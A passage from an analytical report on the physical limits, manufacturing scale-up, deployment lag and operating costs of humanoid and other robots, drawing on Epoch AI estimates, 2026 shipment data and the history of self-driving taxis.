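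Letting operators feel what the robot touches helps modestly. In the household tasks, operators succeeded eight percentage points more often and worked 9% faster with leader arms that push back than with arms that don't. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) tested a system that accounts for the forces on a robot's fingers, and found that the benefit varied with the task and the operator. When novices used it to insert a peg, the thumb pressed slightly less hard than with another method, but the novices also succeeded less often. These tests were small, with 25 novice attempts per task and method.

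Some commercial hands already have touch sensors. The humanoid on the building site had them, and the researchers recorded the readings for training, but the operators couldn't feel what the sensors detected, so they had no way to use the information.

Better software could therefore make today's sensors more useful, but it can do less about fingers that break. A hand's surface also has to withstand rubbing against everything it handles, and even the simple gripper pads in Wang and colleagues' experiments wore through during practice.

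### Motor heat

A robot that is strong enough for a job may be unable to keep doing it. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid copy its operator's whole-body movements. Understanding AI reports that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when it crouched. If the researchers ran the robot for too long, it shut down and collapsed.

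A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its electric current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. A crouching robot's knee motors have to produce torque constantly, even when the robot is still, while a robot with nearly straight legs rests more of its weight on its frame.

The G1 used to overheat badly. According to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a year or two ago it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most, then had to rest for 30 minutes to an hour. Unitree has since improved the design, and operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. Over an eight-hour shift, the G1 could once work for a total of about 37 to 69 minutes, and it can now work for 2.7 to 4.8 hours. A person who takes a ten-minute break every hour works for 6.7 hours.

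Software can also reduce overheating. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) uses the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its 12 motors reaches about 86 °C. Sharing the load between motors helps because a motor's heat rises with the square of its torque. A motor supplying four units of torque produces 16 units of heat. If two motors split that torque equally, each produces only four.

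Robots have difficulty learning to keep their motors cool by trial and error, because a training attempt lasts seconds and motors take tens of minutes to warm up. An extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, although it would eventually add about 20 degrees. The researchers therefore built a model that predicts the temperature each motor would reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. During training, they penalised the highest predicted temperatures, which gave the robot immediate feedback on slow heating, and it learned to walk with straighter legs.

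With a 5-kilogram load, the robot then walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out. A version trained without the penalty overheated after 19 minutes. That comparison may overstate the method's benefit, since Unitree's own software kept an unloaded Go2 walking for about two hours, but other groups have found similar gains. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports that a robot carrying 3 kilograms ran for more than 26 minutes, until its battery ran out, up from 7 minutes. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot with wheels at the ends of its legs overheated after 34 minutes under the maker's software, but its temperature levelled off at about 60 °C under a learned controller.

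These robots all had four legs. For humanoids, the best evidence comes from a team that entered a G1 in the August 2026 robot games in Beijing. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that at first the robot could run only about 50 metres before it cut power to its hot motors and fell. The team added metal plates to carry heat away, trained it to use less torque at the hip and limited its speed. It then finished the 1,500-metre race in 7 minutes 44 seconds, with its electronics one degree below the temperature that would have forced it to slow down. Only seven of the 35 entrants finished.

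Better walking doesn't reduce the torque a robot's arm needs to hold a box. Holding 5 kilograms 40 centimetres in front of the shoulder takes about 20 newton-metres, on top of what the arm itself needs. Software can make the robot hold the box at 20 centimetres instead, which halves that torque and cuts the heat it causes by three-quarters, but the robot can't do this while putting the box on a deep shelf.

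For such jobs, robots need better motors or cooling. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors, but Ségas and colleagues note that liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power use. *RAIPAL* (2026) describes a new humanoid arm that, according to its designers' thermal model, can sustain most of the loads a person can. Understanding AI notes that Unitree builds its robots cheaply and sells many of them to researchers, so the published problems may be worse than those of more expensive machines.

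### Batteries and wear

Once a robot stops overheating, its battery limits how long it can run. The Go2 ran for 174 minutes, which is a good result, but it is a four-legged machine and was on flat ground. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines an expensive humanoid prototype that runs for an hour or two.

Short battery life is more of a nuisance than a barrier, because it is predictable. A robot with a two-hour battery can work 20 hours a day if each recharge or battery change takes no more than 24 minutes. Robots that stay in one place can use mains power. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot in Korea that takes longer than a worker to finish each item but is projected to overtake the worker's total output after about an hour, because the worker gets a ten-minute break for every 50 minutes of work. A person still has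 to load and remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes.

Wear is less predictable, and a short teleoperation test would miss faults that develop slowly, like the bending circuit boards in Agility's robots. Human fingers withstand repeated bending partly because they heal, but a robot finger that closes ten times a minute for 20 hours a day must bend about 4.4 million times a year without healing.

Published data on how long humanoids run between repairs would settle much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Without that data, assumptions about a robot's working life, including the 5,000 hours used above, are mostly guesses.

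### When the power fails

Factories usually deal with a dangerous machine by stopping it and cutting its power. Brakes can hold a robot arm still when this happens, and a wheeled robot stays where it is. Most legged humanoids balance by constantly adjusting their motors, so they fall if the motors stop. The G1's heat protection, for example, saved its motors but made the robot fall on the track.

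Software can prevent some of these falls. Inami's team programmed the robot to slow down when its electronics reached 120 °C and to stop at 127 °C, before the automatic cut-off at 130 °C. A robot can also sit down before its battery runs out. But software can't prevent a fall if a cable comes loose mid-step.

Wheels remove most of this danger, but they can't handle stairs or rough ground. They don't have to limit a robot's reach. Astribot's machine bends at the waist and knees and can reach from the floor to a height of two metres, although its software has to restrict how far it leans so that it doesn't tip over. Wheels have few drawbacks in a warehouse or a hospital with lifts, but the choice is harder for homes, many of which have stairs.

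Safety standards for industrial robots allow machines to work near people in two main ways. The robot can slow down and stop before anyone gets within reach, or it can limit its force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. Both methods work best if a stopped robot is harmless. If a robot is moving at 1 metre a second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6, and it needs one second to stop, the gap between them shrinks by up to 2.6 metres. If the robot is also 1.7 metres tall and might topple after stopping, the safe distance grows to 4.3 metres, which rules out most shared work.

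In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. In a comment on Brooks's essay that year, someone who appeared to speak for Agility confirmed that work had begun on extending the standards to humanoids. The commenter described as "conservative" a plan to have a humanoid that could safely leave its enclosure within 24 months, or by about 2027. Brooks was doubtful in his reply. He expects no humanoid to be certified to share space with people until somebody invents a much safer way for robots to walk on two legs.

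The same problem arises in homes, where there is less control over who is nearby. 1X has made its home robot light and flexible to reduce injuries if it falls, but still excludes families with young children from the trial it plans for late 2026.

### What software can fix

The physical limits differ in how much they have improved since 2024 and in how much better software would help.

| Limit | Change since about 2024 | What software can do | What needs new hardware |
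|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the legs | Large improvement | Spread the load and straighten the legs | Cooling for fast running or heavy loads |
| Heat in the arms | A promising laboratory arm | Hold loads closer to the body | Stronger or better-cooled motors |
| Battery life | Longer walks in tests on four-legged robots | Use less power | Larger or quickly replaceable batteries |
| Sense of touch | Cameras have replaced more of it than expected | Make use of existing sensors | Durable sensors across the whole hand |
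| Fingers | No clear gain in durability | Grip more gently | Strong jointed fingers that last for years |
| Falling | Lighter designs | Sit or stop before a predictable shutdown | Wheels, or legs that stay safe without power |

Cotra is probably right that software is the main limit for light work on flat floors, because operators can already do much of that work with existing arms and grippers. Lee has the better case for machines that must walk among people, use tools all day and last for years. Those machines need new hands and joints, and engineers need months of testing to prove each design durable. A decade is long enough for several rounds of design and testing, so the hardware makes a transition within two or three years very unlikely but doesn't rule one out by the mid-2030s.

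## How fast robots could be manufactured

Developers can copy a new AI model onto thousands of computers in a day, but every extra robot needs its own motors, gearboxes and sensors, and someone has to assemble them. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how quickly robot production could grow if robots became able to do most manual work. The estimates assume that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and they exclude robots that build other robots.

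### Five kinds of robot

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The quadrupeds mainly inspect and guard sites, and growth in their shipments has sped up. Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep* cites the market-research firm IDC, which found that shipments of industrial quadrupeds in the first half of 2026 were 3.6 times those of a year earlier. Revenue was only 2.25 times as high, so the average price fell by more than a third.

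Robot arms do most of the robotic work in factories, but their installations are growing more slowly than those of other types of robot. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). That is growth of about 7% a year, a rate that would double annual output in a decade.

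Humanoids have by far the shortest doubling time, but it is a poor guide to the next decade. Ten more years of doubling every six months would take output to about 17 billion in 2035, or two humanoids for every person alive. Fast growth is easy from a small base, because a company that makes a few hundred robots can double its output with one more assembly line. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, so current orders are weak evidence of how many employers would buy to do useful work. Epoch AI therefore trusts the quadruped trend more. It still gives the humanoid trend some weight, because growth could continue as companies invest in automated production lines for humanoids, which they have barely begun to do.

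So far the trend has held. IDC found that humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were 432% higher than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) put the increase at nearly 300%. These figures imply a doubling every five or six months. But there are early signs of a slowdown. Counterpoint later counted just over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That is about 45% more than the quarterly average for the first half, a pace closer to a doubling every eight months.

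### Tanks, rubber and drones

Robots that could do most manual work would set off a demand shock, a sudden jump in orders in which lack of money hardly limits production. Epoch AI studied how production responded to earlier shocks, mostly in wartime. For each case, it compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Change |
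|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

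Epoch AI's range for the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones, is 1.4 to 2.2 times. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry when the war began, and building one took four years even with enormous government funding. The drone makers started in small workshops rather than conventional factories and still reached more than two million drones a year.

Suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes that humanoid makers will by then be producing about 200,000 robots a year and doubling output every nine months, which is a yearly growth factor of about 2.5. The shock would raise this factor to between 3.5 (1.4 × 2.5) and 5.5 (2.2 × 2.5). After three years, annual output would be between

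200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

humanoids. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 30 million.

Wartime production could lead forecasters to underestimate or overestimate how fast robots could be manufactured. Robots that replace workers might attract far more money than any of these products did. But a government at war can order car factories to build tanks, whereas a robot company has to outbid other users for factories and parts.

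### How long a factory takes

Growth rates alone don't show what would run short, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate based on the supply of parts and the time it takes to build factories.

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or six to nine if the owner spends whatever is necessary. Tesla's Shanghai plant built its first trial cars eight months after construction began. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

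The Chinese times matter most at present because Chinese companies shipped 95% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

Epoch AI estimated how much factory space robots would need using RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility says it will eventually make 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI reduced that target by 40%, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for car factories. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

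That estimate depends on a production target that Agility is far from meeting. Its RoboFab factory makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that rate the same output would need at least 12 times as much space. The similarity between robot and car assembly is a better reason to believe the estimate.

Building 20 such factories would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. At RoboFab's planned staffing, running them would take nearly 800,000, though larger factories should need fewer people per robot. China could supply enough workers in either case. Labour and space therefore look manageable, and the main drawback of building factories is the delay before output can rise.

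### Why reducers set the limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, are the main exception. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of three main types. The calculation below assumes a fairly simple robot without elaborate hands.

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
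|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (used in thighs, for example) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often in elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A robot needs all three types of reducer, so the scarcest type limits production. There would be enough strain wave gears for one million humanoids a year, but only enough planetary and cycloidal reducers for 500,000, which is about 30 times the 2025 output.

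The real limit is lower, because the calculation counts every reducer in the world as available for humanoids. Other machines need them too, including robot arms and quadrupeds. At four planetary reducers each, the quadrupeds made in 2025 would have used over a tenth of the world's supply.

Reducer makers can expand, however. They must work to within micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting low profits to win business from Japanese rivals. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock. If there is a shock, it considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

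Robots with better hands would need more reducers, so manufacturers could build fewer of them. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI thinks designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. If each robot needed 36 strain wave gears instead of 12, current gear output would be enough for only about 330,000 robots. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than other joints, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them. So the robots that companies could mass-produce soonest have simple grippers, which are good enough for a lot of warehouse work but perhaps not for plumbing.

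Shortages of other parts would follow. The world makes enough torque sensors and precise joint sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. These are probably underestimates, because little public data exists, but making 10 million humanoids a year would require several industries to grow at once.

### What the two estimates give for 2030

The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of annual output at the end of 2030, three years after the supposed shock.

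| Type | From past demand shocks | From factories and parts: clearly achievable | From factories and parts: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10 to 30 million | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15 to 60 million | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 150 to 600 million (a range that also covers wheeled robots) | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

More than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers.

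The estimates for humanoids differ mainly in how they treat the delay at the start. The estimate based on past shocks assumes that output accelerates as soon as demand jumps. But companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and reducers would stay scarce for at least a year, which leaves about two years of rapid growth instead of three. Two years at the same growth factors would take output from 200,000 to between 2.5 and 6 million, well within the range that Epoch AI derives from factories and parts. This lower range is more believable, though it may be slightly pessimistic because wartime factories also took time to convert, so the historical growth rates already include some delay.

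Robot arms matter because a general-purpose robot doesn't need legs. Epoch AI gives no 2030 figure for arms, but it expects production of well-established types of robot to double every 10 to 16 months after a shock. The IFR's forecasts imply about 700,000 arms in 2027, which at that rate would grow to roughly 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030. Arms would then be about as numerous as humanoids, but the two would compete for reducers.

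The 2027 date for the shock is an assumption, and the evidence on skill and durability suggests it is too early. Production could grow from a few hundred thousand robots a year to several million within about three years of the shock, whenever it comes. For factories to be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2035, robots would have to become widely useful by about the end of 2032, or a little later if reducer makers have already expanded.

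### How much work the robots would do

A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 140 hours a week. If it is *s* times slower than a person, it does as much as a person would in 140/*s* hours. Dividing by a 40-hour week gives the number of full-time jobs:

jobs per robot = 140 / (40*s*) = 3.5 / *s*

| Speed | Human hours a week | Jobs per robot | 5 million robots | 10 million robots |
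|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 140 | 3.5 | 17.5 million jobs | 35 million jobs |
| 3 times slower | 47 | 1.2 | 5.8 million jobs | 11.7 million jobs |
| 10 times slower | 14 | 0.35 | 1.8 million jobs | 3.5 million jobs |

About 160 million people work in the United States. If 5 to 10 million robots all worked there, they would do the work of 4% to 7% of the workforce at a third of human speed, or 1% to 2% at a tenth. That would be a large change in warehousing or car making, but a modest one in the whole economy. Tripling the robots' speed would add as much labour as tripling their number.

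The conversion is generous in assuming that the robot can work 20 hours a day. Unitree's G1 has to stop so often to let its motors cool that it would work for only 7 to 12 of those hours.

The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. If factories make 10 million a year and each lasts five years, the fleet levels off at 50 million. Working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, those robots would do about 58 million jobs, more than a third of the American total. But a robot that wears out after 5,000 working hours would last only 250 days on that schedule, and the same factories could then sustain a fleet of just under 7 million. Durability could matter more than factory space or the supply of reducers.

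### Where the robots of 2026 went

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000. Chinese industry groups claim higher totals. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that one group counted over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that another counted over 40,000.

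Companies also disagree about what to count. Unitree objects to its rival Agibot counting robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The same article gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use, and the last column below applies those percentages to 22,000 robots.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
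| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data collection and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors and serving customers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Only about 3,900 of these robots went to factories and warehouses. If they all worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, they would do the work of about 4,600 full-time workers. They almost certainly do much less, because IT之家 reports that most such projects were still proof-of-concept tests in the third quarter. Growth in that quarter came mainly from robots in theme parks, shops and reception areas.

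Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, which looks very different from Counterpoint's breakdown. The two may just label uses differently, since Counterpoint's categories also add up to 70% if paid performances count as commercial.

The IFR's narrower count is about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026). That is roughly one for every 86 new industrial robots. According to Ekonomim, the IFR's secretary general said that many of the humanoids in use that year did no directly productive work, because research institutes and companies were using them to collect training data.

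Prices are falling, but perhaps more slowly than the growth in output would suggest. Koetsier reports that IDC's average price for a humanoid fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Shipments rose more than fivefold over that year, or about 2.4 doublings, so 20% cuts would have lowered the price to about $22,000. The actual fall was about 9% per doubling. The comparison is rough, because prices also depend on profit margins and on which models sell. The average includes small, cheap robots that can't do useful work, such as Noetix's Bumi, which costs less than $1,600 according to Daily Maverick.

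If output grew from 50,000 a year to 10 million, an average humanoid would cost about $15,000 at the slower rate and $5,500 at the faster one. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast far lower output, with shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and in September the firm raised its forecast to 750,000. Building that many would take 4.5 million planetary reducers, one and a half times what the world makes now, and reducer makers already plan to expand by more than that. If IDC is right, demand will limit production before the supply of parts does.

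## From a working robot to widespread use

Factories could probably build several million robots a year within three years of a jump in demand, but that jump may be slow to come. Customers first have to install the robots, trust them and earn more from them than they cost. Deployment lag, the time between a working laboratory demonstration and widespread commercial use, varies widely between machines. Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for general-purpose robots, because they also rely on learned software and work in places that were not set up for them.

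### The promises of 2015 and 2016

In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. His son would be old enough for one in four and a half years, which implied a deadline of around the end of 2019. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

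In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the car would carry ride-hailing passengers first and go on sale to consumers later. Ford had no such car in service by the end of 2021. The following year, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving software.

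Lyft's president, John Zimmer, went further in *Lyft Co-Founder*, predicting in September 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years and make car ownership as outdated as the DVD by 2025. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, and in 2025 Waymo, the American market leader, served five major cities, according to Brooks.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

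The technology did eventually work. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, and it now operates in 15 American cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026). Its fleet has 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Bloomberg estimated that more than 2,600 Waymos were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in September (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). The United States has almost 300 million registered vehicles, so roughly one in 65,000 is a Waymo.

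Growth was fast once the service had started. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, doubling roughly every seven months, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026, but in November it was still reporting "over half a million". FutureSearch (2026), an automated forecasting service, rates the target highly unlikely, although the cars' weekly mileage rose by about half, to 6 million miles, between the second quarter and late November.

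Tesla runs driverless taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals and began carrying the public in September 2026. This is roughly the service Ford had promised for 2021. IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports that Tesla has also begun selling the car to invited customers, who can use it only inside Tesla's service areas. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars in November, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

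In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. Adding Waymo's fleet and Tesla's cars in Texas brings the total to almost 8,800, excluding Baidu, the largest Chinese operator. Goldman Sachs estimated about 7,000 robotaxis worldwide in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026).

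### What held the cars back

Rare situations caused most of Waymo's trouble in 2026. The company began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three more cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways within a week, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

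CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other failures, including cars that entered flooded streets, stopped working in a power cut and passed school buses with flashing red lights. In late 2025, Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from passing the buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are now asking whether the change worked, because most of the violations happened after it. Engineers learn of many such problems only when a car encounters them, and the first fix may fail, so they can't simply work through a list.

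It also takes a long time to prove that a car is safe. Roughly one American dies in a road crash for every 80 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that driverless cars do better, a company would need them to drive about three times that distance, 240 million miles, without a death. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in 40 weeks, but a pilot fleet of 100 cars with the same mileage per car would need about 35 years. Companies therefore rely on less serious crashes as evidence, and Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. A good average isn't enough for California, which also wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones.

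Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there, which slows its expansion. Its Los Angeles service grew by three neighbourhoods in November, to a little over 210 square miles. Regulators also cause delays. Waymo still can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles International Airport, and the federal road-safety agency sent Tesla 21 questions about whether a car without manual controls meets its standards.

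Finally, somebody has to look after the cars. Brooks counts three groups behind Waymo's service: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software is unsure how to proceed, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. The cars also need charging, and drivers in San Diego County complain that the cars take up public charging stations. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, many Chinese companies avoid some of this expense by supplying the technology and leaving partners to own and run the fleets.

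These causes apply unevenly to other robots.

| Cause of delay | Factory and warehouse robots | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | Fewer, because the owner controls the site | Very many, because every home differs, though most mistakes are cheap |
| Proof of safety | Easier if an enclosure keeps people out | Quick for broken dishes, slow for burns and falls |
| Mapping | One building that changes little | A robot can map a home itself, but residents keep moving things |
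| Regulation | Mostly existing machine-safety standards | Little for folding laundry, probably more for helping frail people |
| Upkeep | Staff nearby can free a stuck robot | A technician has to visit each home |

Unlike a car on a freeway, most robots can also stop when they are unsure without creating a new danger. An arm that stops over a box only loses time. Brooks says that his company's wheeled warehouse robots have no remote operators, and that a worker can redirect one by taking hold of its handlebar.

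Factory robots should therefore spread faster than robotaxis did, if they are skilled enough. The case is weaker for household robots. They avoid most of the regulation, but they have to handle more variety than cars do, and each one brings in less money to cover its upkeep.

### Brooks's ten-year rule

In a 2024 passage quoted by Understanding AI, Brooks wrote that he had rarely seen a new technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. He argued that engineers need that time to learn how well a method works and to make failure unlikely when the robot works on its own.

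For self-driving cars, the lag depends on which demonstration it is measured from. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway near Munich, 33 years before Waymo's public service in Phoenix. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's cars on Highway 101 in California, ten years before driverless rides began in San Francisco. Freeway rides in California began three years after that, and later ended because of incidents, including one on Highway 101.

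Robot vacuums went from prototype to widespread use more quickly. Electrolux showed a prototype on British television in 1996 and began selling it in 2001. A company Brooks co-founded launched the Roomba in 2002, and he says the company has since put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. A robot vacuum is light and slow, and it harms nobody if it misses a patch of carpet.

Warehouse robots also came into use faster than usual. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, had robots carrying shelves for large retailers within about five years, and Amazon bought the company in 2012. Kiva made the job easier by keeping people out of the robots' area and putting markers on the floor to show the robots where they were.

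Surgical robots fit the rule better. Researchers at SRI International built a prototype for remote surgery around 1990, and American regulators cleared the da Vinci robot, which drew on that work, in 2000. Getting from prototype to clearance took about ten years even though a surgeon controls the da Vinci's movements, so it didn't have to operate autonomously.

The rule seems about right for machines that can seriously hurt people, but too pessimistic where mistakes do little harm or the owner can simplify the site. Laundry folding has already moved faster than the rule implies. Weave's robots were folding customers' clothes within 16 months of Physical Intelligence's first general model. But people help Weave's robots remotely, so Brooks could fairly reply that the robots aren't yet working by themselves.

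Widespread use also comes long after a first deployment. Brooks, an experienced roboticist, estimates from his own reading of history that even software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of large-scale deployment. But Waymo's rides grew tenfold in under two years, so a service can expand quickly where it already works.

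### What an hour of robot work costs

The robot itself is usually less than half the total cost. Customers also pay engineers to connect it to their other equipment, and then pay for supervision and repairs.

Suppose a warehouse buys a wheeled robot that works 5,000 hours a year (about 16 hours a day, six days a week) and lasts three years. The amounts below are illustrative, though the $30,000 price is close to IDC's average for a humanoid.

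| Cost | Assumption | Per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $30,000 | $2.00 |
| Set-up and integration | $45,000, paid once | $3.00 |
| Repairs and spare parts | $6,000 a year | $1.20 |
| Software and electricity | $4,000 a year | $0.80 |
| Total before human help | | $7.00 |

The robot itself accounts for 29% of this total. Now suppose it needs a person's help for a share *h* of its working time. Helpers earn $30 an hour but spend half their shift waiting for a robot to get stuck, so each hour of actual help costs $60. If the robot takes *s* times as long as a person, the work that a person does in an hour costs

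*s* × (7 + 60*h*)

dollars.

| Share of time needing help | Cost per robot hour | Cost per human hour of work, at half human speed | Same, at a third of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00 | $14.00 | $21.00 |
| 1% | $7.60 | $15.20 | $22.80 |
| 3.6% (as at Ultra) | $9.16 | $18.32 | $27.48 |
| 10% | $13.00 | $26.00 | $39.00 |
| 25% | $22.00 | $44.00 | $66.00 |

If a warehouse worker also costs $30 an hour, a robot working at half human speed saves money as long as it needs help less than 13% of the time. At a third of human speed, the limit is 5%. Cutting the time it needs help from 10% to 5% saves $3 an hour, more than the customer would save if the robot were free. Reliability can therefore matter more than price, at least for robots this cheap.

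Korn Ferry's *The Robot Revolution* (2026) puts the price of a humanoid at $150,000 to $500,000, far above IDC's average. If a $150,000 robot lasted as long as one at IDC's average price, and repair costs rose in proportion to price, it would cost almost $20 an hour before counting any human help. At half human speed, it would cost almost $40 to do what a person does in an hour, so it could not compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour.

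The half-speed robot does 2,500 hours of human work a year, worth $75,000. With Ultra's level of help, it costs about $21,000 a year to run, so the customer recovers the initial $75,000 in about 17 months. If the robot needs help 10% of the time, payback takes just over two years. Korn Ferry reports that industrial robots usually pay for themselves within one or two years, so many buyers would probably accept a 17-month payback but hesitate if it took more than two years.

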